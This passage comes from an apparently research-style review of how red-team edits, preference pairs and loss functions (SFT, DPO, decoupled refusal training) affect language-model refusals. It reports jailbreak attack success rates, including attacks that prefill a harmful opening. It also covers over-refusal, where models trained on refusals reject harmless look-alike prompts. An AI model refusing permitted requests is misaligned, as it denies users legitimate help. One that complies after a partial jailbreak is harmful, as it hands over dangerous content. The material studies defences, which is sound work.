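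One experiment compared SALT with SFT and DPO using GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters. SALT scored 0.394 for word overlap with the edited notes, SFT 0.381, and the better of two DPO settings 0.379. On a second measure of overlap, the scores were 0.320, 0.292 and 0.301, respectively. The differences are small, but they come from the loss function, because all three methods used the same edits from the same human editors.

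Yao and colleagues suggest that DPO does badly here because it penalizes the whole rejected draft, although most of its words are fine. However, words before the first edit cancel out in the DPO loss because both versions share them in the same context. After the first edit, the same word follows different text in each version, and DPO can raise its probability in one and lower it in the other. In the earlier bleach and ammonia example, SALT would directly penalize the one word the editor changed, "safe".

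The method is less suited to refusals written from scratch, because they share little text with the threatening drafts they replace. The researchers had a similar problem when they treated independently written summaries as edits. To keep training stable, they first had to reduce the share of changed tokens from 46% to 19%, which meant discarding about a fifth of the data.

Small edits can cause problems for SFT too. When Wang and colleagues trained their editing model by SFT on people's edits, it returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when given criticism of clear faults. They think the model learned this shortcut because people had left most of the early tokens unchanged, so copying gave a low loss on most of the text. The researchers then trained a reward model to prefer good edits to poor edits and to unchanged answers, and used it for reinforcement learning. The copying stopped,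 although the Arena Hard score rose only from 86.4 to 87.0.

An assistant that learns from alternatives does not see the unsafe draft when it answers, so it cannot copy the draft in this way. But if a writer only lightly edits a draft, most of the SFT target is text the model was already likely to produce, and the few words that matter for safety contribute little to the loss.

*HelpSteer3* also shows how a project's rules can determine which answers get corrected. Its organizers did not send an answer for editing if most annotators had rated it "not helpful", because it would need a complete rewrite. Many unsafe answers would fall into that group.

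### Corrections and comparisons with the same loss

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested corrections and comparisons under more controlled conditions. They used ten simulated control tasks, including walking robots and driving, where the true reward is known. A program generated 10,000 items of each of six kinds of feedback. Each comparison marked which of two stretches of behavior earned more reward. Each correction paired a stretch of behavior with a better one that an expert program produced from the same starting situation. The researchers trained the reward models for both with the same Bradley–Terry loss, so the difference was in the data.

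Neither corrections nor comparisons were best on every task. Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks, and the most reliable was descriptive feedback, which gave the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions. The closest equivalent in safety training might be a statement about a class of requests, such as "messages meant to intimidate someone are unacceptable". The parallel is loose because descriptive feedback in this study was a number rather than a sentence.

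Reward models trained on corrections agreed less with the true reward than those trained on comparisons, yet agents trained with them could still perform well. Metz and colleagues found only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the agent's performance. Moderate errors in the feedback sometimes improved the results, particularly for corrections. The researchers suspect that the errors mostly affected pairs of similar quality, which led the model to rely on clearer differences. Combining all six types of feedback matched the best single type in one task but did no better than average in another.

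Controlling the data made the experiments less realistic. They involved no human feedback or language model, and each correction came from an expert that was nearly always right. A red teamer writing about poison gas or medication may not be right as often.

### Who writes the safe answer

The pattern from Stronger Preferred also appears in safety training. *More is Less* (2025) compares several ways of building preference pairs for DPO and measures the attack success rate, the share of attacks that draw a harmful answer. The rate was lowest when the model wrote both answers and a reward model chose the safer one. It was highest when a stronger model's answers were used directly as the preferred answers. Choosing from several models' answers gave a rate in between. The study concludes that models learn safety better from their own outputs than from examples by stronger models or humans.

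This result is more relevant to red teamers' alternatives than the results on general ability are, and it is evidence against simply pairing a person's refusal with the model's unsafe answer. It does not show that human authorship is the problem, because an answer the model did not write also tends to be further from its usual wording. It also does not show how well DPO would work if a person edited the model's own safe attempt.

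*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that safety pairs often reinforce refusals that the model would rarely write on its own, which leaves refusal as a narrow exception to its normal behavior. It proposes using preferred responses that are safe and helpful but close to what the model would write anyway. A red teamer might therefore pick the best of several refusals from the model and correct it, instead of writing one from scratch.

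The writer's style can also have side effects. *SafeChain* (2025) reports experiments on two models that reason at length before answering. SFT on 40,000 answers by GPT-3.5, an older model that does not reason this way, made them safest but weakened their mathematics and coding. SFT on the SafeChain dataset, whose answers include such reasoning, also improved safety and left those abilities intact. UnsafeChain, another 2025 dataset, is closer to red teaming because it consists of corrected answers to prompts that had first drawn unsafe ones. It differs in both its prompts and its answers, so measuring the value of the corrections would require a control with the same prompts.

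The writer's instructions also matter. At OpenAI, Yuan and colleagues compared training that rewards refusals with training that rewards any safe and helpful answer. In controlled experiments on safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, the second approach maintained or improved safety and made safe answers more helpful. Although the models generated their own answers in both cases, the results suggest that a person told to write flat refusals may produce worse training data than the same person told to write safe and helpful answers.

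### Training a model to stop partway

A red-team record can also train a model to recover after it has begun a harmful answer. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024) found that when two Llama 3 models refused, refusal words appeared within the first five tokens 99.5% of the time. A model trained on such text gets little practice at stopping later, so an attacker who gets it to start complying can often get the rest of the answer.

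Decoupled refusal training adds two training tasks, using examples that each contain a harmful prompt, a harmful answer and a safe reply. In the first, the model sees the prompt and the opening of the harmful answer, cut at a random length, and learns to continue with the safe reply. In the second, it learns to give a high probability to the word "sorry" after every token of the harmful answer.

The researchers trained Llama-3-70B on 60,000 ordinary instructions and a few thousand safety examples, then tested it against six kinds of attack. Four require only written prompts, while the other two require more access to the model, such as the ability to remove the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. The table shows average attack success rates, with the DPO figures averaged from the results for each attack.

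| Safety training | Four prompt-only attacks | Two attacks with more access |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on 6,000 safe replies | 63.6% | 84.5% |
| SFT on 3,000 safe replies | 66.1% | 85.3% |
| DPO on safe and harmful answers | 54.1% | 74.5% |
| SFT with harmful openings | 55.8% | 30.5% |
| SFT with "sorry" at every position | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| Both additions | 11.8% | 3.0% |

DPO was trained on the same safe and harmful answers as the full method but reduced successful attacks far less, which is strong evidence that the loss matters. Doubling the number of safe replies for SFT made hardly any difference. With both additions, the model sometimes began a harmful answer and then stopped. In one set of attacks, it resisted 79 of the 82 prompts that had defeated ordinary SFT, in 41 cases by stopping after it had started to comply.

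Most of the improvement came from training a single word, which contains no reason for refusing, so successful attacks can fall sharply without new information about what makes a request harmful. The researchers checked that the model remained good at mathematics, general knowledge and following ordinary instructions, but those tests do not target harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the safe replies, and a version of Llama 3 that the researchers had deliberately made harmful wrote the rest.

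A human-written alternative could replace the safe reply, but the stopping point would have to be chosen carefully. In the ex-partner example, the threatening draft begins by saying how much the sender misses the other person. Training the model to say "sorry" at every position would include positions after those affectionate words but before any threat. The model could then learn to stop because the prompt asks for intimidation, or because a message to an ex has turned sentimental. Testing it with a request for a sincere apology to a former partner would help show which of these it had learned.

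## Preference pairs that are too similar and the loss of refusals

DPO can widen the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one while making both less probable. Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, other answers must gain whatever probability these two lose. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In refusal training, the answers that gain may be harmful.

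### How preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

The effect is easiest to see when each answer is a single token. Before choosing a token, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding. Every token in its vocabulary has a list of the same length, called the token's unembedding. To score a token, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum, the inner product, is the token's logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each one and dividing each result by their total.

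In an invented model with a three-word vocabulary and two-dimensional embeddings, the hidden embedding is (0.2, 0.5), and the unembeddings are (20, 10) for "No", (30, 0) for "Never" and (−20, 20) for "Yes". The logit of "No" is $20 \times 0.2 + 10 \times 0.5 = 9$, and the other two logits are both 6. If a developer trains this model to prefer "No" to "Never", DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never", which is (−10, 10). A step of 0.01 times that difference moves the hidden embedding to (0.1, 0.6).

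| | Logits: No, Never, Yes | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9, 6, 6 | 91% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Halfway through the step | 8.5, 4.5, 8 | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| After the step | 8, 3, 10 | 12% | 0.1% | 88% |

The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown from 3 to 5, which lowers the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.60 with $\beta = 0.1$, even though the model now usually says "Yes".

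The first number in each unembedding can be read as how negative the word is. "Never" is more negative than "No", so subtracting the unembedding of "Never" from that of "No" gives a vector that points away from negativity and toward "Yes". The logit of "No" also falls because "No" is so similar to "Never". Its inner product with "Never" is 600, while its inner product with itself is only 500, so pushing "Never" down lowers the logit of "No" by more than pushing "No" up raises it.

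Training changes the unembeddings too, but in this example that alters the logits by less than 0.01. More generally, Razin and colleagues prove that in the single-token case, the preferred token can't lose probability if the hidden embedding stays fixed. When both the hidden embedding and the unembeddings can change, they show that the preferred token's probability falls faster if its unembedding is more similar to the rejected token's, and if the unembeddings of other likely tokens point in the direction of the difference between the two. In Gemma-2B, a small open model, the difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" had a length of 0.16 along the direction of "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it, so very little of the update was specific to "No".

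The researchers also tested this by asking three models whether they would say a given statement, with one-word answers. After a round of SFT, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt for 100 steps. In OLMo-1B, the steepest fall in the probability of "No" was from 0.85 to 0.01 on average. The probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 by the fifth step, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to "no" in lower case with a space before it, a harmless change. In Gemma-2B, words such as "yes" were among those whose probability rose most early on in only a few of the ten runs, and the probability of "No" had also risen by the end. The reversal can therefore be temporary, but a developer who stops training at the wrong step would release a model that answers "Yes".

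### The CHES score

In longer answers, the model has a hidden embedding at every position, and these affect displacement as well. Razin and colleagues summarize their effect in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}},\; \sum_{k'=1}^{|y^-|} h_{x,\,y^-_{<k'}} \right\rangle - \left\lVert \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}} \right\rVert^2.$$

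Here $h_{x,\,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt $x$ and the first $k-1$ tokens of answer $y$, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The score is the inner product of the two answers' summed hidden embeddings, minus the inner product of the preferred answer's sum with itself. If the preferred sum is (3, 1), a rejected sum of (4, 0) gives $12 - 10 = 2$, while (0, 3) gives $3 - 10 = -7$. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability.

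The derivation of the CHES score assumes that training can move each hidden embedding freely, and it replaces coefficients that were mostly positive in practice with 1. The score still worked well in tests on general chat data. The researchers sorted preference pairs by CHES score into groups of 512 and trained a separate copy of each model on each group. In all three models, the probability of the preferred answers fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the groups with the lowest scores. Edit distance did not predict the falls.

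Longer rejected answers tend to raise the score, so in their refusal experiment the researchers used a version that divides the first term by $|y^+||y^-|$ and the second by $|y^+|^2$.

### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

The refusal experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two models that already refused most unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues took 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench and kept 85% of them for training. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. The researchers preferred refusals to other answers and used a reward model to break ties. More than 70% of the resulting pairs contained two refusals.

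DPO training on these pairs made both models refuse less often. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma, and it fell by similar amounts on the held-out test prompts. One prompt was a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two original answers were short refusals that ended with the same offer to help with something else, but after training it wrote the email.

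Nothing in the data encouraged the models to be more helpful, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result. In most of the pairs, as with "No" and "Never", DPO was lowering the probability of a refusal.

The researchers then compared several changes to the training. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the preferred answers and the effect on refusals.

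| Training | Gemma | Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an added SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO on refusals paired with harmful answers from various models | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

The filtered pairs gave better results than the SFT term, even though the preferred refusals still lost probability. The exact text of a long refusal can become far less likely while the model continues to refuse in different wording, so safety depends on which answers gain probability.

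Some of the benefit of filtering could come from training less. Five percent of the training pairs is only about 18, which would be a single update at the batch size used, compared with about twelve for the full set. Other results suggest that the type of pair matters as well. Refusal rates fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals, and also when they trained only on pairs of two harmful answers. Refusal rates did not fall when every pair contained a refusal and a harmful answer, although that run used a learning rate a fifth as large.

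### Small edits and other remedies

Pal and colleagues had already studied this problem in their 2024 paper on a model called Smaug. According to Razin and colleagues, they showed in controlled settings that DPO can lower the probability of preferred answers when the two answers in a pair differ by only a few edits. Mathematics is especially vulnerable because few answers are correct, so probability displaced from a correct answer almost always goes to a wrong one.

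In the earlier bleach and ammonia example, the words after the edit are the same in both versions. DPO raises their probability in the corrected version and lowers it in the original. If the model's hidden embeddings at those positions are nearly the same, the two updates interfere, and the corrected sentence can become less likely.

Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model trained with DPO-Positive, notes that the method's advantage over DPO is clearest for pairs with small edit distances. The simpler SFT term in the table adds $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets its strength, so there is always some pressure to make the preferred answer more likely.

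Other developers remove pairs whose answers are too close in safety. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project, describes scoring answers in its safety data from 1 to 5 and keeping only pairs in which the preferred answer scores above 3 and at least 1 point higher than the other. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) sets similar thresholds. These filters exclude pairs of equally safe refusals, but under the LLM-jp-4 rule a refusal scoring 5 could still be paired with one scoring 4. Neither filter measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are.

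Filtering out similar pairs also discards whatever the model could learn from them. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that DPO gave worse results on general chat data as the rating gap between the answers shrank. Using DPO on the pairs with larger gaps and then SFT on the preferred answers from the rest worked better than DPO alone. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the similar pairs in a different way in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*. Their method makes small random changes to the model, checks whether each one both raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one (which DPO does not check), and combines the results into an update.

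Researchers still disagree about what causes displacement. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to DPO scoring answers without accounting for all those missing from the data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) identifies a mathematical condition that a loss must meet to resist displacement, and reports that a loss designed to meet it reduces the problem. Under either account, similar pairs could still make displacement worse. But developers have reason to be cautious about new losses, since *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a test in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for multiple comparisons.

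### Displacement toward too many refusals

Making preferred answers less likely does not always reduce refusals. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained models from eight open families on a standard safety preference dataset. DPO again made preferred answers less likely, which they show for Gemma-2, but it greatly reduced successful attacks across the models. It also increased false refusals and lowered answer quality.

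The difference probably comes from the rejected answers. In Razin and colleagues' data, most of them were refusals, so lowering their probability also made the model less likely to refuse. If a rejected answer is harmful, lowering its probability pushes the model away from complying, possibly too far. Cherednichenko and Klypa did not vary how similar the answers were, so their experiment does not test this explanation.

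Their own loss, Suan, has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}} = -\log \sigma(g + \tau) + \beta\left(\log \cosh \frac{d^+}{2} + \log \cosh \frac{d^-}{2}\right).$$

Here $g$ is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, while $d^+$ and $d^-$ measure how far each answer's log-probability has moved from its value under the reference model. The first part has little effect on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and the constant $\tau$, set to 1, makes that effect fade sooner. The second part grows whenever either answer becomes more or less likely than under the reference model. It therefore directly penalizes a fall in the preferred answer's probability, which the DPO loss does not. Suan resisted attacks nearly as well as DPO and caused fewer false refusals.

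### Why minimal revisions can still help

These results seem to conflict with D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' finding that minimal revisions made the best training pairs in their experiment. The choice of loss function partly explains the difference. Their large gain came from APO-zero, which explicitly raises the probability of the preferred answer, while DPO on the same revisions barely helped. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) applies a similar principle to training models to write code. It pairs a faulty program with its corrected version and excludes the lines they share from the penalty on the faulty one.

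Similar wording and similar internal representations are also different things. The model may represent "No" and "Never" in much the same way, or two refusals that share little text. GPT-4-turbo's revisions were minimal only compared with fresh answers, and they still replaced much of the original wording. A very small edit, however, leaves the two answers similar in both wording and representation. For identical answers, the terms of the CHES score cancel to zero, whereas clearly different answers often score well below zero.

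Some evidence favors similar pairs even with DPO. *MCCE* (2025), a study of searching for new molecules, found that training was smoother when the paired molecules had similar structures. This was based on the loss curve, however, and the loss can fall smoothly while the preferred answer becomes less likely.

For safety, what an edit changes matters more than how many words it changes. Suppose a model begins by objecting to a request and then writes "With that said, here's how", followed by instructions. An editor who deletes everything after the objection makes the answer safe. The shared opening cancels out in the DPO loss, so training lowers the probability of the harmful part. If the editor instead improves an answer that was already a refusal, training lowers the probability of a refusal. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) suggests a further problem.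 It proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a broad class of losses that includes DPO cannot improve a model where it is weak without moving it away from the ideal where it was already optimal.

### What this implies for a lightly edited refusal

None of these experiments used refusals edited by people, so we can only infer what they imply for red teamers. Suppose the model refuses to write the message that would frighten an ex-partner, but gives the vague reason that it "wouldn't be right". A red teamer keeps the refusal and changes the reason to say that a threat would make the ex fear for their safety. This edit isolates the reason better than a fresh reply would, because almost everything else stays the same. But that similarity also makes the pair risky for plain DPO, because the model probably represents the two refusals in similar ways.

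The edited refusal is probably safest as an SFT target. Raising the probability of the new reason takes some from the old one, but nothing in the SFT loss lowers the probability of the rest of the refusal, which both versions share. A developer who wants to use DPO could pair the edited refusal with a threatening draft that the model wrote for the same prompt. That should protect refusals better, but the contrast would then be mainly between refusing and complying, so the improved reason would have less influence. Adding an SFT term or a DPO-Positive penalty might let the developer keep the original pair. Ranking a bare refusal below a full alternative also seems less risky in reward model data, because that training changes the reward model's scores, not the probability that the language model will refuse.

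The developer could not tell from a falling loss whether any of these choices had worked. They would have to pause training periodically and test the model on both harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. Both tests are needed because displacement can reduce refusals, as Razin and colleagues found, or occur alongside too many refusals, as Cherednichenko and Klypa found.

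## Experiments with matched pairs of prompts

Most of the experiments so far compared different responses to the same prompt. Prompt pairs instead vary the prompt. The two prompts in a pair need different responses, and by Lipton's difference condition, nothing they share can explain why.

Researchers tested this idea on text classifiers several years before the refusal experiments described below. A classifier assigns a label to a text, such as "positive" or "negative". The label corresponds to the decision to refuse or comply, so these experiments provide evidence about that decision but not about how to word a reply.

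### Editing a text until its label changes

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of 2,500 IMDb film reviews while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Workers spent about five minutes on each edit and earned $0.65 for it. The researchers checked every edit and rejected about 2%. A dataset that combines original texts with edited versions like these is called counterfactually augmented data.

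The table shows the accuracy of two classifiers. The support vector machine (SVM) is a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, and BERT is a language model already trained on a large body of text.

| Training data | SVM, original reviews | SVM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
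| 1,700 originals and their edited versions | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The SVM trained only on the original reviews did little better than guessing on the edited ones. It had learned to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones, although both words describe a film's genre. The workers left such words unchanged, so in the combined data "horror" appeared in both the positive and negative versions of the same review and no longer predicted the label.

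The pairs also helped on other kinds of text. Kaushik and colleagues tested five types of classifier on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Training on pairs beat training on the same number of original reviews in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews, for example, rose from 80.0% to 85.1%.

A model might instead learn to recognize edited text. BERT could tell original reviews from edited ones 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This did no harm here because both groups contained positive and negative reviews. It could matter in safety training if every harmless prompt were an edited version of a harmful one, since signs of editing would then predict the right response.

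### A causal explanation and a test of it

Kaushik and other colleagues later proposed a reason why the edits work. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a simplified model in which one feature of a text, such as its sentiment words, determines the label. A second feature, such as genre, only tends to accompany the first. If a classifier could measure the sentiment words perfectly, it would give genre no weight. If it measures them with some error, genre supplies part of the missing information. Setting the other quantities in their formula to 1 gives the weights

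$$w_{\text{sentiment}} = \frac{3}{3+2s}, \qquad w_{\text{genre}} = \frac{s}{3+2s},$$

where $s$ is the variance of the measurement error. With no error the weights are 1 and 0, and with $s = 1$ they are 0.6 and 0.2. An editor who reverses the sentiment and leaves the genre alone breaks the link between genre and label. Genre then gets no weight, even if the classifier still measures sentiment imperfectly.

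This account implies that the words people edit are the ones that matter on unfamiliar text. To test this, the researchers replaced words in the original training reviews with random ones and retrained the classifiers. Replacing the words that editors had changed lowered the SVM's accuracy by about 11 percentage points on IMDb and 28.7 on Yelp. Replacing the words that editors had left alone lowered it by about 10 points on IMDb but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. BERT's accuracy on Yelp fell by 31.4 points when the edited words were replaced and by 13.6 when the unedited words were. Replacing words that automatic methods had picked out as important did not produce the predicted pattern.

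The same paper has one of the few direct comparisons between human and automatic edits. The researchers used four programs to reverse the sentiment of the reviews. BERT scored 83.3% on Amazon reviews after training with human edits, and between 61.8% and 78.4% with automatic ones. The programs date from 2017 to 2020 and produced much worse text than current language models do, so the gap may have closed since then.

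### When edited pairs do not help

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found no such advantage in natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers in the first Kaushik study had edited examples for this task too, expanding 1,700 originals to a set of 8,300. Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on that set and on 8,300 unedited examples, then tested it on sentences from other kinds of writing. The model trained on the edited set did better than one trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than the one trained on the unedited set of the same size.

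It was also less varied, with about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences. One test added the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which doesn't change the correct label. On that test, training on it even gave worse results than training on the 1,700 originals. Huang and colleagues concluded that if editing an example takes as long as writing a new one, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data. They still considered edited examples useful for testing models.

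Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace the mixed results to a narrow range of edits. In one example, the premise describes a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis that the two children are eating something follows from it. An editor can make the hypothesis contradict the premise by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If editors only change the verb, "two" appears equally often with both labels. The classifier then learns to ignore numbers, just as it learned to ignore "horror", even though a wrong number is a good reason to label a hypothesis a contradiction. Joshi and He prove for a simplified model that if the edits cover too few of the real reasons for a label, training with them can be worse than training without them.

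Their experiments found the same problem in crowdworkers' edits. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits that only inserted words. It scored 79.3% on new edits of that type and 55.0% on edits that changed a negation, compared with 74.9% and 69.3% after training on unedited data. Including more types of edit in the same amount of data raised accuracy on unfamiliar text.

The edits also strengthened a misleading cue. Hypotheses containing words such as "no" and "not" were already more likely to be contradictions, and in the edited data they were even more likely to be. On examples with a negation but no contradiction, training with the edits lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7%. A red teamer could create a similar problem by making every harmful prompt harmless in the same way. If all the harmless versions mentioned Halloween, a model could learn to write threats for anyone who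 mentions it.

### Sexism and hate speech

Detecting abusive posts is the closest of these tasks to refusal, because both involve deciding whether a text is harmful. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) compared classifiers trained with and without edited posts. They tested the classifiers on abusive and non-abusive posts that mention women, religious groups or other identities. The results below are for BERT on tweets and on HateCheck, a set of purpose-written test cases. A false positive is a harmless post labeled as abusive, and a false negative is an abusive post that the classifier misses.

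| Task and test | False positives, without edits | False positives, with edits | False negatives, without edits | False negatives, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

Classifiers trained on edited data caught more abuse in every row, but in three of the four they also flagged more harmless posts. Sen and colleagues think this happens because editors often make an abusive post harmless by changing its identity words. If replacing "women" makes a sexist post acceptable, a classifier may learn from the pair that the word "women" signals sexism. Many harmless posts contain the same word, including those by people reporting sexism. On HateCheck, training only on edits to identity words produced the most false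 positives. For hate speech, mixing these edits with others, such as added negations, reduced false positives without lowering the overall score.

A red teamer could make the same mistake with the ex-partner prompt. Replacing "my ex" with "my party guests" might make a request for a frightening message harmless, but the word "ex" would then appear to be the problem, and the model might refuse other requests about former partners. The earlier pair, in which a frightened user asks for help replying to an ex, avoids this because both prompts mention the ex.

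### Harmless look-alikes in refusal training

Red-team data often contains only prompts that the model should refuse, whereas the classifier datasets already contained every label. The dispute over the classifier datasets was therefore about whether matched examples were better than unmatched ones. With red-team data, adding harmless prompts could help even if they don't match any of the harmful ones.

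*WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao et al., 2024) provided early evidence of this with a dataset called WildJailbreak. GPT-4 wrote about 50,000 harmful requests and the same number of harmless ones that resembled them in form. Language models also wrote disguised versions of both kinds, using tactics, such as role-play, found in real users' conversations. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions together with different parts of the dataset.

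| Safety data | Disguised harmful prompts that succeeded | Disguised harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Harmful prompts only | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts | 1.7% | 1.6% |

The harmless prompts removed almost all false refusals on this test but slightly reduced safety. On XSTest's safe prompts, refusals fell only from 10.0% to 8.8%. The dataset matched harmful and harmless prompts as groups, not one to one, so Jiang and colleagues' results don't show whether individual matching adds anything.

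### The same event with a different request

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, used individually matched prompts. They wanted an assistant that refuses to write propaganda or manipulative political arguments but still answers factual questions about the same subjects. An automated generator took harmful political prompts and produced two new ones from each, keeping the event or institution and changing the user's request. In one pair about Australia's refugee policy in 2020, the harmless prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in carrying it out, and the harmful one is an instruction to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation.

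In the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, mostly on responses it had written itself. For harmful prompts, they added an instruction to refuse and used a classifier called WildGuard to check that the model had refused. They then trained the model on these refusals with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For harmless prompts, they penalized the model for departing from the token probabilities it had before safety training.

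They trained several versions of the model, each on a different combination of data:

- Refusals of between 32,000 and 40,000 harmful political prompts, the basis of most versions.
- About 5,000 harmless prompts from the pairs.
- About 5,000 harmless prompts on general subjects from SafeChain, with either SafeChain's answers or Qwen's own.
- About 12,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about the word "attack" in election campaigns.

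Training on refusals alone raised refusals of harmful political prompts from 9.5% to 84.8%, but it also raised false refusals on XSTest from 2% to 74%. The researchers then tested the effect of training on matched pairs, using 1,539 new pairs that the same generator had made from a separate set of prompts. Adding the harmless halves to the training data reduced false refusals on the new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, but it also reduced correct refusals from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model answered 443 more harmless requests and 64 more harmful ones.

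López-Ávila and colleagues report results for harmful and harmless prompts separately, but their figures set limits on how often the model handled both prompts in a pair correctly. Before the change, it did so for at most 67.1% of pairs, because it answered only that share of harmless prompts. Afterwards it did so for at least 83.6%, because it mishandled only 12.3% of harmful prompts and 4.2% of harmless ones. The model could not have improved this way by refusing or answering everything on a subject.

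The other comparisons show which data produced which effect:

- General harmless prompts were not enough. After 12 rounds of training, a version with refusals and the SafeChain data still refused 53.0% of the harmless halves of the new pairs. Adding the harmless halves to its training data reduced this to 4.6%. The same change in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a second model, reduced false refusals from 82.0% to 28.7%.
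- The benefit was local. In that experiment, false refusals on XSTest stayed at 13.2% for Qwen and rose slightly for the second model. The harmless prompts that sound dangerous did reduce false refusals on XSTest.
- The source of the answers seemed to matter. Replacing SafeChain's answers with Qwen's own reduced false refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%, with a modest rise in unsafe answers on general tests. The researchers had also checked Qwen's answers but not SafeChain's, so the improvement may not be due to authorship alone.
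- Checking the answers to the harmless halves of the pairs made no significant further difference.

They also tried to recover harmful prompts for which Qwen had failed to produce a usable refusal. One attempt per prompt left about 20% without a usable refusal, while repeated attempts with stronger instructions left 0.2%. They do not claim that any way of filling these gaps was best overall.

The experiment did not compare the pairs with harmless political questions that match no particular harmful prompt. Five thousand ordinary questions about elections and governments might have worked as well as the harmless halves of the pairs. The experiment shows that a model needs harmless examples near the boundary between requests it should answer and requests it should refuse, but not that those examples have to come in pairs.

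In both pairs that the paper prints, the prompts also differ in form, since the harmless prompt is a question beginning with "What" and the harmful one is a command. If this is common in the data, a model could do well by refusing political commands and answering political questions. The new pairs would not expose this shortcut, because they come from the same generator. Harmless commands such as "Summarize both sides of the debate" would help test for it. One of the printed questions also refers to a military coup in Pakistan in 2019, which did not happen, so a good answer would have to correct the user as well as comply.

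### Losses that compare two inputs

Two other studies from 2026 used losses that compare different inputs directly, which the losses in the political experiment did not.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* starts by explaining why refusals spread to harmless prompts. When a model trains on a refusal to prompt $x$, its probability of refusing another prompt $x'$ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity $K(x', x)$. This similarity is high if training on the two prompts would change the model's parameters in similar ways. The researchers found that it was high between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes and stayed high throughout ordinary SFT.

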